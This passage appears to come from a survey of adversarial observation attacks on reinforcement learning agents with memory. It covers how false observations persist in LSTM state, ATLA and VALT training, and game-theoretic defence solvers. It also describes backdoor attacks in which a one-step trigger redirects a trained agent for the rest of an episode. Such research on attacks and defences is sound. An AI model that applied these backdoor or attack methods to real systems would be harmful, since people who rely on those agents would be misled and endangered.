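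The usual SA-MDP attacker, which chooses each false observation based only on the true state, would give this victim a score of 5, but the real worst case is 0.

A victim can make its memory harder to infer by changing it at random. Suppose it switches sensors with probability $q$ before each step after the first, where $q$ is at most 1/2. An attacker that sees the state and past actions can always infer which sensor the victim used last, so it forges that one. The victim is then right only if it has just switched. Its expected total is $0.5+9q$, which is 1.4 for $q=0.1$ and 5 for $q=0.5$. Random switching helps only while the memory stays private, because an attacker that can read the memory still reduces the total to 0.

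### How a false observation stays in memory

Unlike the sensor choice in this example, most memories change in response to what the victim sees, so false observations can affect its behaviour long after the attacker stops sending them.

In a window of $k$ observations, a false one stays for exactly $k$ steps and then drops out. A recurrent network has no such cut-off. Suppose the attacker alters a single observation, and let $e_t$ be the difference between the resulting hidden vector and the one the victim would otherwise have had. If the difference is small and all later observations are the same in both cases, then

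$$e_{t+1}\approx J_{t+1}\,e_t,\qquad J_{t+1}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}(h_t,o_{t+1})$$

where the matrix $J$ measures how strongly the new hidden vector depends on the old one. If $J$ shrinks every difference, the effect of the attack fades. If it preserves differences in some direction, the attack can leave a lasting trace there.

In an LSTM, the forget gate largely controls how long a disturbance to the memory lasts. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 for each memory cell, and the network multiplies the cell's old value by it before adding new information. If the gate stays at 0.9 and nothing else about the update changes, about 0.5% of a disturbance is left after 50 steps. At 0.99, about 61% is left. A victim that has to remember something for hundreds of steps needs gates close to 1, and a false version of that information will last just as long.

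The gates depend on the input, so a false observation can also make the network erase correct information. If the victim saw that information only once, at the start of the episode, later accurate observations won't restore it. The damage can also last without involving memory, because a false observation may cause a bad action that leaves the victim in a worse state.

In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) produced an extreme case of persistence in memory. They trained an LSTM agent to cross a grid with holes while seeing only the cells around it. The agent normally went to the user's destination, but a pattern that appeared for a single step made it head for the attacker's destination for the rest of the episode. In a 27-by-27 grid with 27 holes, the attack worked in 99.6% of 1,000 runs.

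Yang and colleagues also examined the network's memory. Some values jumped when the pattern appeared and soon returned to normal, while others stayed shifted for a long time. When the researchers changed some of the values that stayed shifted by hand, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes. This happened without showing the agent any pattern, which is good evidence that the memory itself carried the effect.

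This attacker, however, had the unusual power to control the victim's training. In an ordinary agent with the same architecture, the pattern caused no lasting shifts in memory, and the agent still reached the right destination. Nobody had optimised the pattern against that agent, so the result doesn't show that ordinary agents are safe. In an empty 23-by-23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's destination without seeing the pattern, after an ordinary series of observations had shifted the same kind of memory value. Yang and colleagues suggest that such sequences could also mislead LSTMs without a backdoor, but leave open how to find them efficiently.

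Later backdoor attacks relied on shorter memory. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), the victim has to remember its opponent's trigger after the trigger ends. The paper describes an LSTM's memory as fading gradually over hundreds of steps, so the attacker trains the victim to lose as fast as possible. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits both the trigger and its effect to 10 steps, because longer ones would need a more complex network and more training. These figures reflect what was convenient for the attacker, so they aren't upper limits on how long a false observation can affect a policy.

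In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a model of the environment and carry a recurrent state. Nobody had tampered with the agents during training. The tests covered 20 robotics and control tasks with camera images, and the attacker could read all of the agent's internal workings. Some attacks tried to change the action directly, while others tried to push the internal state away from its normal value or disrupt the model's predictions. Attacks on the internal state and the predictions could do as much damage as attacks on the action.

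*ARB4WM* compares attacks on every frame, on half of the episode and on occasional frames, and finds early or frequent attacks especially harmful. A corrupted memory would explain this, but so would an early mistake that leaves the robot in a bad position with more of the episode left. Restoring the victim's memory to its clean value after an early attack, without moving the robot, would help separate the two explanations.

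### Reading the memory and rewriting it

Many attacks on frame-stacking victims compute a perturbation for the whole stack of frames at once. But by the time the attacker has seen the latest frame, the victim may already have stored clean copies of the earlier ones. Changing those would require access to the victim's memory as well as its camera.

Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, let their attacker read the victim's memory but not write to it. They argue that an attacker that could rewrite the memory wouldn't need carefully computed perturbations. Their attacker prepares a perturbation in advance that works on almost any input. One version, UAP-O, adds the same pattern to every frame in the stack. This suits cases where the attacker can't change old frames, because it can add the pattern to each frame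 as it arrives and the pattern stays in the stored frame.

Adding the prepared pattern takes about 0.027 milliseconds, well within the roughly 17 milliseconds between frames in a game running at 60 frames per second. In three Atari games, the attacks reduced victims' returns by up to 100%, even though no pixel value could change by more than 0.01. An attacker can evidently do great damage to a frame-stacking victim without changing anything already in its memory. The attacker uses the victim's network to prepare the pattern, but doesn't have to adapt it to what the victim currently remembers.

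### Does knowing the memory help in practice?

The cleanest test would compare two attackers on the same recurrent victim, with the same limits and the same view of the true state, but give only one of them access to the victim's memory state. None of these experiments does exactly that, but two come close.

Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2023), in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers to play simulated football against fixed victims. The attacker controls the opposing team, so it influences the game through its own play, without tampering with the victim's observations. Some attackers could also read the victim's internal activations, its action probabilities or its estimate of how well it was doing. Across 20 victims, the best of these attackers did as well after 5 million training steps as the black-box attackers, which lacked this access,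 did after 50 million, and were still ahead at the end of training.

That large advantage isn't evidence about hidden memory, because the victim's only memory was a stack of four frames, which the attacker also saw. An attacker with the victim's weights could have computed the activations from those frames. Seeing the activations directly meant that the attacker didn't have to learn how the victim processes the game. This suggests that giving a learning attacker the memory state could help even when it could work out the memory for itself.

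The other near-comparison is in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 results for LSTM victims trained without a defence. An attack called MAD uses the victim's network to find the perturbation that most changes the victim's current action. The Snooping attack, which has no access to that network, trains a recurrent network to imitate the victim from 100 observed episodes, then runs MAD on the imitation. The learned attack also uses an LSTM, so it can keep its own record of the episode and plan ahead. The scores are average rewards per episode.

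| Simulated robot | No attack | MAD | Snooping | Learned attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker2d | 2785 | 2471 | 2286 | 1523 |
| Ant | 5696 | 3800 | 3723 | −513 |
| HalfCheetah | 5609 | 4768 | 4088 | −886 |

(The paper also covers Hopper, but it gives exactly the same Snooping score and spread for the victims with and without memory, which looks like a copying error.)

MAD did no better with the real network than with an imitation. The scores vary a lot between episodes, so the small differences on Walker2d and Ant mean little. Both attacks also target only the current action, and an attacker that isn't trying to change the policy's memory gains less from knowing its exact contents.

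The learned attack did far more damage, but this doesn't show that its memory was the reason. The memoryless learned attack had already reduced the rewards of memoryless Ant and HalfCheetah victims to −872 and −660, so planning ahead may account for most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker an LSTM to make sure it was strong enough, and they don't report results for a memoryless attacker against the same victims. The recurrent attacker also didn't always find the worst case. On Walker2d, the older Robust Sarsa attack reduced the reward further, to 1259.

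## Training a victim with memory

So far, the victim's policy has been fixed while the attacker looked for its best response. If the attacker sees the true state and the victim's memory, this only requires solving an MDP. Finding the victim's best response to a fixed attacker is harder, because the victim has to act on observations that the attacker has altered.

### What a fixed attacker does to the task

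In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved a lemma about the victim's side of the problem. Suppose the attacker sends $\tilde o$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(\tilde o\mid s)$, and this rule never changes. The victim then faces a POMDP. Its states, actions, rewards and transitions are those of the original task, and its observation function is the attacker's policy:

$$O(\tilde o\mid s)=\nu(\tilde o\mid s)$$

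A fixed attacker acts like a bad sensor, since it can't adapt its false observations to the victim. A victim that knew $\nu$ could estimate the true state with Bayes' rule, using $\nu$ as its sensor model.

The best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory, so the best victim generally does too, even if it could see the full state before the attack. The three-state ring illustrates how much memory can matter. The victim earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. Suppose it starts in state 1 and the attacker always shows it state 1. A memoryless victim always gets the same input, so it can only choose a fixed probability of moving on. The best probability is about 0.1, which gives a discounted return of about 61 at $\gamma=0.99$. A victim that remembers whether it has moved can move once and then stay, which earns 100. This plan ignores the observations, so it also earns 100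 against every other observation attack. It works because the victim knows where it started and its moves never fail, which is rarely true of a walking robot.

A victim can beat some fixed attacks without memory. If the attacker shows state 2 when the victim is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise, a victim that knows this can reverse its usual reactions and earn the full 100. Memory helps when the attacker sends the same observation in states that require different actions.

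The lemma assumes an attacker that reacts only to the current state. If the attacker has its own memory $n$, the victim still faces a POMDP, but the hidden state is now the pair $(s,n)$.

None of this applies to an attacker that pushes the robot instead of altering its observations. As Zhang and colleagues point out, once that attacker's policy is fixed, the victim still faces an MDP. The pushes become part of the transition function, and the victim observes the true state.

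As a proof of concept, they returned to the small grid world where misreporting the victim's position by one square repeatedly leads it into a trap. They gave the corresponding POMDP to SARSOP, a solver that concentrates on the beliefs an agent is likely to reach if it acts well. The resulting finite-state controller had eight memory states, almost cancelled the attack's effect, and earned close to the maximum reward.

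That is a good result against this attacker, which had optimised its false observations against the old memoryless policy. The attacker wasn't adapted to the controller, so the experiment doesn't measure the controller's worst-case value.

### Why nobody computes the best defence exactly

Solvers such as SARSOP can't handle problems as large as controlling a simulated robot. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* also proves that finding even a near-optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The result holds even if both sides may use only Markovian policies.

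The proof is short. Take any POMDP and rewrite it so that each state $s$ produces exactly one observation $o(s)$, which makes the problem only polynomially larger. Now treat it as a fully observable task under attack, and give the attacker the perturbation set

$$B(s)=\{o(s)\}$$

The attacker's only permitted move in each state is to send the observation that the POMDP would have produced. The best defence is therefore the best policy for the original POMDP. Solving POMDPs is NP-hard, so finding the best defence is NP-hard too.

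The attacker in this proof makes no choices, so the difficulty comes entirely from the victim not seeing the state.

If the victim does see the true state and the attacker can't touch its observations, the problem becomes tractable. Suppose the attacker can only replace the victim's action $a$ with some $a^\dagger$ from an allowed set $B(s,a)$, and the task ends after a fixed number of steps. The victim can then work backwards from the last step:

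$$V_h(s)=\max_a\min_{a^\dagger\in B(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a^\dagger)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a^\dagger)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

For each action, the method finds the most harmful replacement, then picks the action whose worst replacement does the least damage. This takes polynomial time, and the resulting policy needs neither randomness nor a record of past observations. McMahan and colleagues extend the method to attacks on the state and, if there are finitely many possible rewards, to attacks on rewards. They also show that discounted tasks without a fixed end are tractable under similar conditions, provided the attacker's only aim is to hurt the victim.

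NP-hardness describes the worst case, so some observation attacks can still be easy to defend against. In the paper's lava grid, the defended agent passes between the two corner regions where the attacker can act and still earns the full return of 3.

### Alternating training

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues replace exact solutions with two neural networks that train against each other. They call the method ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. One round goes as follows:

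1. The program freezes the attacker and runs the victim against it for a batch of steps, recording the perturbed observations, the victim's actions and the rewards.
2. PPO uses these records to improve the victim.
3. The program freezes the victim and runs a second batch, recording the true states, the perturbations and the negated rewards.
4. PPO uses these records to improve the attacker, and the next round begins.

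The victim can be memoryless or have an LSTM. In the recurrent case, training uses a form of the recurrent policy gradient, a method from 2007:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^n\mid h_t^n)\,A_t^n$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded episodes and $\theta$ stands for the victim's weights. The history $h_t^n$ contains the actions and perturbed observations of episode $n$ up to step $t$. The LSTM compresses this history into its memory state. $A_t^n$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the victim's average from that history. The update makes actions with a positive $A_t^n$ more likely and the others less likely, and PPO limits how far the probabilities can move in each update.

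The gradient also trains the memory. If the victim takes a harmful action because of a false observation it received 30 steps earlier, the gradient passes back through those 30 memory updates and adjusts how the network stores such observations. In these experiments it goes back at most 100 steps, so damage that appears more than 100 steps after a false observation gives no direct signal about what the victim should have stored.

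Each network gets one update per round, so neither finishes learning its best response to the other. Even if they did, alternating training could cycle through the same policies. In the three-state ring, a memoryless victim that treats its observations as the true state loses everything to an attacker that reports state 1 as state 2 and every other state as state 1. The victim's best response is to reverse its reactions. The attacker can then do just as much damage by reporting states 1 and 2 correctly and state 3 as state 2. Against that attacker, the victim does best by treating its observations as the true state again.

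The published checkpoints don't prove that this happened on the robots, but progress was uneven. One Hopper victim's score under the Robust Sarsa attack fell from 3181 after 80% of its training to 2244 at the end.

### Did memory help?

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims for each method and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that victim's lowest average reward under six types of attack, including the learned attack. "Smoothness" is SA-PPO's penalty for changing actions when the observation changes slightly.

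| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Memoryless, no defence | 636 | 1086 | −872 | −660 |
| LSTM, no defence | 784 | 1259 | −513 | −886 |
| Memoryless, smoothness only | 1076 | 2908 | 2511 | 3028 |
| Memoryless, ATLA | 976 | 2213 | 33 | 2170 |
| LSTM, ATLA | 1224 | 3219 | 716 | 2485 |
| LSTM, ATLA and smoothness | 1772 | 3239 | 3765 | 4806 |

An LSTM without adversarial training provides almost no defence. This makes sense, because every observation in ordinary training is accurate and complete, and the victim gains nothing by learning to check one against another.

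With ATLA, the LSTM victim does better on all four robots. The gap is large on Walker2d, but the HalfCheetah gap of 315 isn't convincing because scores vary so much between episodes that the standard error of the difference is about 360. Each score comes from a single victim, so the table doesn't show how much of any gap is due to luck in training.

Adding a smoothness penalty raises the Ant score from 716 to 3765, a far larger gain than memory gave. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a policy poorly suited to unreliable observations, which ATLA is meant to fix, and a network that overreacts to tiny changes in its input, which smoothness fixes more directly. Ant has 111 input numbers, compared with 11 for Hopper, so an attacker has many more small changes to combine. On Hopper, strengthening the smoothness penalty never brought the memoryless victim up to the level of the ATLA victims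 with an LSTM, and the strongest penalty cut its reward to 1436 when it was not under attack.

The best method in the paper has a memory, but the table has no memoryless victim with both ATLA and smoothness, so we can't tell how much the memory contributes.

### What the attacker knew about the memory

ATLA's published algorithm gives the attacker only the current true state, which isn't enough against a victim with an LSTM. Zhang and colleagues tested their LSTM victims against attackers that also had LSTMs, but neither the paper's appendix nor the code's documentation mentions giving those attackers the victim's hidden vector.

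In the *ATLA robust RL* documentation, Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the test attack as ordinary ATLA training with the victim's learning rate set to zero, and they switch off the randomness in the victim's actions for the final evaluation. An attacker with a good enough memory could then in principle track the victim's memory state, but it would have to learn how the victim's LSTM works from rewards alone.

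There is direct evidence that the learned attacks fell short. Against the victims with an LSTM, ATLA and smoothness, the older Robust Sarsa attack did more damage on two of the four robots: 3239 against 3663 on Walker2d, and 4806 against 5058 on HalfCheetah. (The code's documentation lists the higher figures as the "strongest attack", so anyone comparing methods should use the paper's.)

The scores of LSTM victims are therefore upper limits on their worst-case values. These limits are probably looser than those for memoryless victims, whose attackers had no hidden vector to infer, so the comparison is biased in favour of memory by an unknown amount. A simulator could easily pass the hidden vector to the attacker during training and testing. This might produce stronger victims as well as more reliable scores, since Casper and colleagues found that attackers with access to the victim's internal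 state make better training opponents.

### Memory without adversarial training

Two years before the ATLA paper, Russo and Proutiere observed in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019) that an attack turns the victim's task into a POMDP. They were more optimistic than the ATLA paper, concluding that a recurrent victim should be harder to attack even if it hasn't been trained against an attacker. They also saw an advantage in leaving the attacker out of training, since the victim then wouldn't specialise in resisting one particular attack.

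One study compared DQN with its recurrent version, DRQN, on two simple control tasks. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, a learned attack reduced the DQN victim's return by 49.9% and the DRQN victim's by 16.8%. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, the reductions were 16.5% for DQN and 13.8% for DRQN.

The MountainCar result is weaker evidence for memory than it looks, because there was only one DRQN victim per task and the attacker chose each perturbation from the current state alone. Some of DRQN's apparent resilience may be due to the attacker not taking its memory into account. Zhang and colleagues' recurrent attackers did enormous damage to undefended LSTM victims, although on harder tasks and with a different training algorithm.

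Schott and colleagues argue in their 2024 survey that recurrence might still help, because a policy that acts on a sequence depends less on any single observation. This is a good argument when the attack is brief, but it is weaker here because these attackers alter every observation and can push them all in the same direction.

### Newer tests

ATLA has scored lower in later tests than it did in 2021. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, retested it with a wider range of learned attacks, using the LSTM version where the original code provided one. They also introduced VALT, a memoryless method with two versions, of which the table shows VALT-SOFT. VALT and the undefended victims in the table both use SAC, which needs fewer training steps than PPO because it reuses old experience.

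| Lowest score under attack | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ATLA with LSTM, 2021 | 4806 | 1772 | 3219 | 3765 |
| ATLA, 2025 test | 3504 | 1806 | 2359 | 2408 |
| SAC, memoryless, no defence | −51 | 2979 | 337 | −1953 |
| VALT-SOFT, memoryless | 3584 | 2986 | 4981 | 2757 |

(The ATLA victims include the smoothness penalty except on Walker2d.)

ATLA did worse on three of the four robots. Stronger attacks probably explain part of this, but the victims seem to have come from new training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

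VALT-SOFT beats ATLA in every environment, though only narrowly on HalfCheetah. This does not show that memory is unnecessary, because a fair test of memory would have to keep the training algorithm the same. On Hopper, SAC with no defence scores 2979, well above the recurrent ATLA victim, so the choice of algorithm can matter more than either memory or adversarial training.

VALT also avoids training a separate attacker. An attacker's expected return is the victim's with the sign flipped, so the victim's own value estimates already indicate which perturbations are worst. VALT-SOFT chooses among them with probability

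$$\nu(\tilde o\mid s)\propto \exp\!\big(-V(s,\tilde o)/\alpha\big),\qquad \tilde o\in B(s)$$

where $V(s,\tilde o)$ is the victim's estimated value if it receives $\tilde o$ in state $s$, including a bonus for varied actions. A small $\alpha$ concentrates on the worst perturbations, and a large one makes the choice almost random. Training took between 0.5 and 3 million steps, compared with 10 to 20 million for ATLA.

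Extending this to a victim with memory would require the value to depend on the memory state as well, as $V(s,m,\tilde o)$. SAC's use of stored experience would also be a problem, because memory states recorded early in training would no longer match those the updated network would produce.

Transformer victims have been tested much less in this way. The nearest evidence in Schott and colleagues' survey comes from image recognition, where transformers were no more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks, although they performed better on unfamiliar data. That is weak evidence of how a transformer would handle a long history of false observations.

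Nakanishi and colleagues also tried explicitly alternating between training a SAC victim and a PPO attacker. This did worse than VALT-SOFT on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, and fell to −354 on Ant. They suspect that alternation struggles because the two sides have to learn at well-matched speeds to reach a point where neither can improve.

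## Games in which both sides remember

Alternating training may cycle through the same policies, because each side adapts only to the other's current policy. Solving for both policies together avoids this. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The game is zero-sum, since whatever one side gains the other loses.

Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that if both sides remember everything they have seen and done, and the distribution of starting states is fixed, then the most robust victim policies, those with the highest worst-case value, are exactly those that belong to a Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same result by having the victim commit to a policy first and the attacker respond. If the victim instead prepared for one announced attack, the attacker could lie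 about its method and use another. When the attacker's only aim is to hurt the victim, committing first does not put the victim at a disadvantage, and the solution is again a Nash equilibrium.

### No policy is best from every starting state

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that a memoryless victim under attack may have no policy that is best from every starting state. Their counterexample is the three-state ring, where the victim earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The table gives the returns of four plans at $\gamma=0.99$. All four plans ignore the observations, so no observation attack can change their returns.

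| Victim's plan | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move once, then stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Move twice, then stay | 99 | 0 | 99 |

A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3 and at least 50 from state 1. To earn 100 from state 3, the victim must never move while in that state. The attacker can make state 3 look like any state, so a memoryless victim must stay no matter what it sees. It would then also stay in state 1, where staying earns nothing.

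The last two plans use memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues show that no use of memory can do well from all three states, because the attacker chooses the observations that the victim remembers. Suppose that a victim earns something from state 1 when the attacker reports the truth. It keeps seeing "state 1", so it must have some chance of moving after some number of these reports. If the victim instead starts in state 3, the attacker can report "state 1" the same number of times. The victim's history is then identical, so it has the same chance of moving, and leaving state 3 earns nothing. Its worst-case return from state 3 is therefore below 100.

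Fixing the distribution of starting states removes the conflict, since each policy then has one worst-case score instead of three. If all three states are equally likely, always staying scores 66.7, moving once scores 66.3 and moving twice scores 66.0. Always staying is the best of all policies in this case, because an attacker can show the same state at every step, which gives the victim no information to react to. If the starting state is equally likely to be state 1 or state 2, moving once is best and scores 99.5.

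Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a best policy exists for games of limited length. Kaplowitz and colleagues extend this result to endless games by using discounting, which makes distant rewards negligible. However, the policy can perform badly if the assumed start is wrong. For example, the plan that scores 99.5 earns nothing if the episode instead begins in state 3.

### Turning the attack into a one-sided game

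To compute an equilibrium, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable game, for which a solver already exists. One player sees everything, including the other's past actions and observations, while the other sees only its own. Both players act simultaneously in this game, but in an observation attack the victim sees the false observation before it acts.

The conversion splits each step into two half-steps:

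1. In state $s$, the attacker chooses $\tilde o$ from $B(s)$, while the victim has only a dummy action that does nothing. The game moves to $\bar s$, a copy of the state, and the victim receives $\tilde o$.
2. In $\bar s$, the victim chooses its real action $a$, while the attacker has only a dummy action. The victim earns its reward, the environment moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and the victim receives a blank observation.

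Restricting each side to its dummy action keeps the conversion from adding choices that the original game didn't have, such as using an idle move to send a signal. Discounting now happens twice per step, so the discount factor becomes $\sqrt\gamma$, or about 0.995 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The reward arrives one half-step late, so the conversion also divides it by $\sqrt\gamma$:

$$(\sqrt\gamma)^{2t+1}\,\frac{R(s_t,a_t)}{\sqrt\gamma}=\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$$

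Every pair of policies yields the same payoffs in both games, so an approximate equilibrium of the new game is an equally good approximate equilibrium of the old one.

McMahan and colleagues instead use a turn-based game, which needs no dummy actions. It has the four small steps of their meta-MDP plus a fifth in which the victim chooses its action, so the discount factor is $\gamma^{1/5}$. Like the meta-MDP, the game covers noisy sensors and other kinds of attack. But for observation attacks, they leave the computation to existing solvers for such games, and the problem is NP-hard. If the attacker has goals other than hurting the victim, they know of no general method.

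The two approaches should be compatible. If the sensors are noisy, the one-sided game's state can be the pair $(s,o)$ of true state and sensor observation, as in McMahan and colleagues' game. The attacker would still see everything, so the same solver should work, though the game would be larger.

### How the solver works

The solver comes from Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, which develops a method that Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, first presented. It assigns a value to each belief $b$ that the victim could hold about the state:

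$$V(b)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\Big[\mathbb E[R]+\gamma\sum_{a,o}\Pr(a,o)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the victim's action probabilities for this step only, and $\nu$ gives the attacker's probabilities in each state. The belief after action $a$ and observation $o$ is $b_{a,o}$. The converted game uses $\sqrt\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so the solver can't store $V$ exactly. Instead, it keeps a lower and an upper bound and narrows the gap between them at the beliefs that matter for the solution. The lower bound is a list of victim strategies, each with the return it guarantees from every state, much like the table for the ring. For a given belief, the solver averages each row, weighting every state by its probability, and takes the highest result. The upper bound is a list of beliefs, each with a return that no victim can exceed. The true value is a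 convex function of the belief, so a straight line between two of these points is also a valid upper bound.

The search starts from the initial belief. At each belief it solves the one-step game twice as a linear program, once with each bound standing in for future rewards. It then follows the action and observation for which the gap between the bounds most exceeds the tolerated gap, weighted by their probability. The tolerated gap grows with depth because discounting shrinks the effect of later errors. Once the gap is within tolerance, the search works back to the initial belief, tightening both bounds along the way. It repeats this until the gap at the initial belief is below a chosen $\epsilon$.

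The belief $b_{a,o}$ depends on how the attacker behaves, which a real victim doesn't know, but the victim doesn't need the belief to play. Each strategy in the lower bound specifies action probabilities and a continuation for every action and observation, so the victim only has to sample an action and follow the matching continuation. The strategy's guarantee holds against every allowed attacker, including one that departs from the equilibrium.

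Horák and colleagues solved pursuit, patrolling and search games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. Kaplowitz and colleagues adapted the solver so that each side can choose only from its allowed actions, and proved that it still stops with an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium.

### What memory is worth

Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game to show how much an attacker can gain from memory. The victim first chooses A or B. After A, the state is equally likely to be 2 or 3, and after B it is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The attacker reports the state, but it can report state 1 only as 1 or 2, state 2 as 2 or 3, and state 3 as 3 or 1. The victim then makes a final choice, which earns one of these rewards:

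| Final choice | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An attacker that remembers the first choice can make its reports useless by always reporting 3 after A and 2 after B. The victim can then do no better than choose B at the end, which earns 2 or −2 with equal probability, so the value of the game is 0.

The attacker does best to report state 2 as state 3 after A and truthfully after B, but a memoryless attacker can't remember which action the victim took. Its best compromise is to report state 2 truthfully half the time and as state 3 otherwise. Suppose the victim starts with A and the attacker always reports state 3 truthfully. A quarter of the time the report is 2, so the victim knows the state is 2, chooses B and earns 2. The rest of the time the report is 3, and the victim chooses C and loses a third of a point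 on average. The victim's expected return is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0.25.

Kaplowitz and colleagues give 0.25 as the value when both sides are memoryless, but this figure assumes that the victim responds to a known attacker. If the victim must commit first, as in the usual definition of worst-case value, a memoryless victim can guarantee only 0. The best attack on a fixed memoryless victim needs no memory, so taking the attacker's memory away doesn't protect it. To guarantee 0.25 against memoryless attackers, the victim has to choose A or B at random and remember its choice. After A it answers a report of 2 with B and anything else with C. After B it answers a report of 3 with B and anything else with A. The highest returns that each kind of victim can guarantee are therefore:

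| | Attacker without memory | Attacker with memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Victim without memory | 0 | 0 |
| Victim with memory | 0.25 | 0 |

The victim's memory helps here only if the attacker has none. In general, memory never lowers what a side can guarantee, because that side can ignore it. Giving both sides memory can help either one, depending on whether the victim gains more from spotting inconsistent reports or the attacker gains more from fitting its reports to earlier events.

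In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the victim gained more. The experiment covered 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames:

| Setting | Value to the victim |
|---|---:|
| No attack | 0.857 |
| Attack, both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| Attack, both sides without memory | 0.759 |

The attack lowers the victim's value by about 0.098 when neither side has memory and by 0.040 when both do. The memoryless figure is approximate, while the solver's bounds place the value with memory between 0.8166 and 0.8169.

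This is encouraging for victims with memory, but the researchers had to arrange the test so that observations mattered. From the game's usual start, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so the victim could ignore the screen and no observation attack could hurt it. They therefore searched for two starting positions with similar screens and started the game from each with equal probability. The attacker could change the screen just enough to make one position look like the other, which took about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if it spread the change evenly. The result shows that memory can help in a real game, but not how often it does.

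### The cost of an exact answer

Kaplowitz and colleagues also ran the solver on randomly generated games in which the victim has four actions at each step. The depth is the number of steps in the original game, and an exploration is one search from the initial belief.

| Depth | States | Time (seconds) | Explorations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 | 2,564 |
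| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 | 18,000 |

These times are for one core of a laptop processor. The last two steps multiplied the time by about 42. At that rate, a game of depth 20 would take roughly 9,000 years. Memory is an even tighter limit, since the game of depth 10 already used 8.6 gigabytes.

Solving Freeway took only 2.07 seconds despite its greater depth, because the researchers merged states that behave alike. This left 5,242 distinct situations, compared with 87,375 in the random game of depth 8. The number of situations the victim can tell apart thus matters more than the number of steps. Merging would help less in an environment with little repeated structure. For larger games, Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest estimating the values with neural networks, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

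### Why the attacker has to see everything

The method requires the attacker to see the true state and the victim's whole history. The attacker can then calculate the victim's belief from that information and its own policy. The victim does not need to guess what the attacker believes about the state, because the attacker knows the state. A single belief therefore summarises the game for both sides.

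The lower bound also depends on the attacker seeing the state, because the attacker can then choose its best attack separately for each starting state. The victim's guaranteed return is therefore the average of its guarantees from the individual states, so the solver can store a strategy as one number per state.

Suppose instead that, in the tiger problem, the attacker can forge the victim's readings but its own readings are noisy. A forged "left" then depends on where the attacker thinks the tiger is, so the victim needs a belief about the attacker's belief to interpret it. The attacker has to predict that interpretation, so it needs a belief about what the victim believes about the attacker's belief. Horák and colleagues call this the problem of nested beliefs, and in general the nesting has no natural end.

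Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) explain in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* why the usual step-by-step calculation doesn't work when both sides remember. A player's own history isn't enough to predict the next reward, because the reward also depends on what the opponent has seen and will do. The two histories together would be enough, but neither player knows both.

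Solving later steps in isolation can also produce a bad strategy. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. Suppose the first player chooses secretly by flipping a coin, and the second chooses afterwards. If we solve only the second player's step, always choosing heads is as good as any other strategy, since they all win half the time. But it is a bad strategy for the whole game, because a first player who expected it would always choose heads and win.

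Delage and colleagues replace the belief with an occupancy state, a probability distribution over pairs of histories, one for each player. This restores a recursive equation but makes the problem much larger. In the one-sided version of the tiger problem, the belief is a single number. If both players remember, and each has two actions and two possible observations per step, then each has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories after five steps, and the occupancy state covers more than a million pairs.

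*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a distribution over hidden states and both players' histories. Neither player can observe this distribution, so each plans with the set of distributions consistent with its own past decision rules. The method finds near-optimal strategies for games of limited length and matched or beat earlier methods on standard test games. It could in principle handle an attacker that sees only part of the environment, but the number of histories still grows exponentially with the length of the game.

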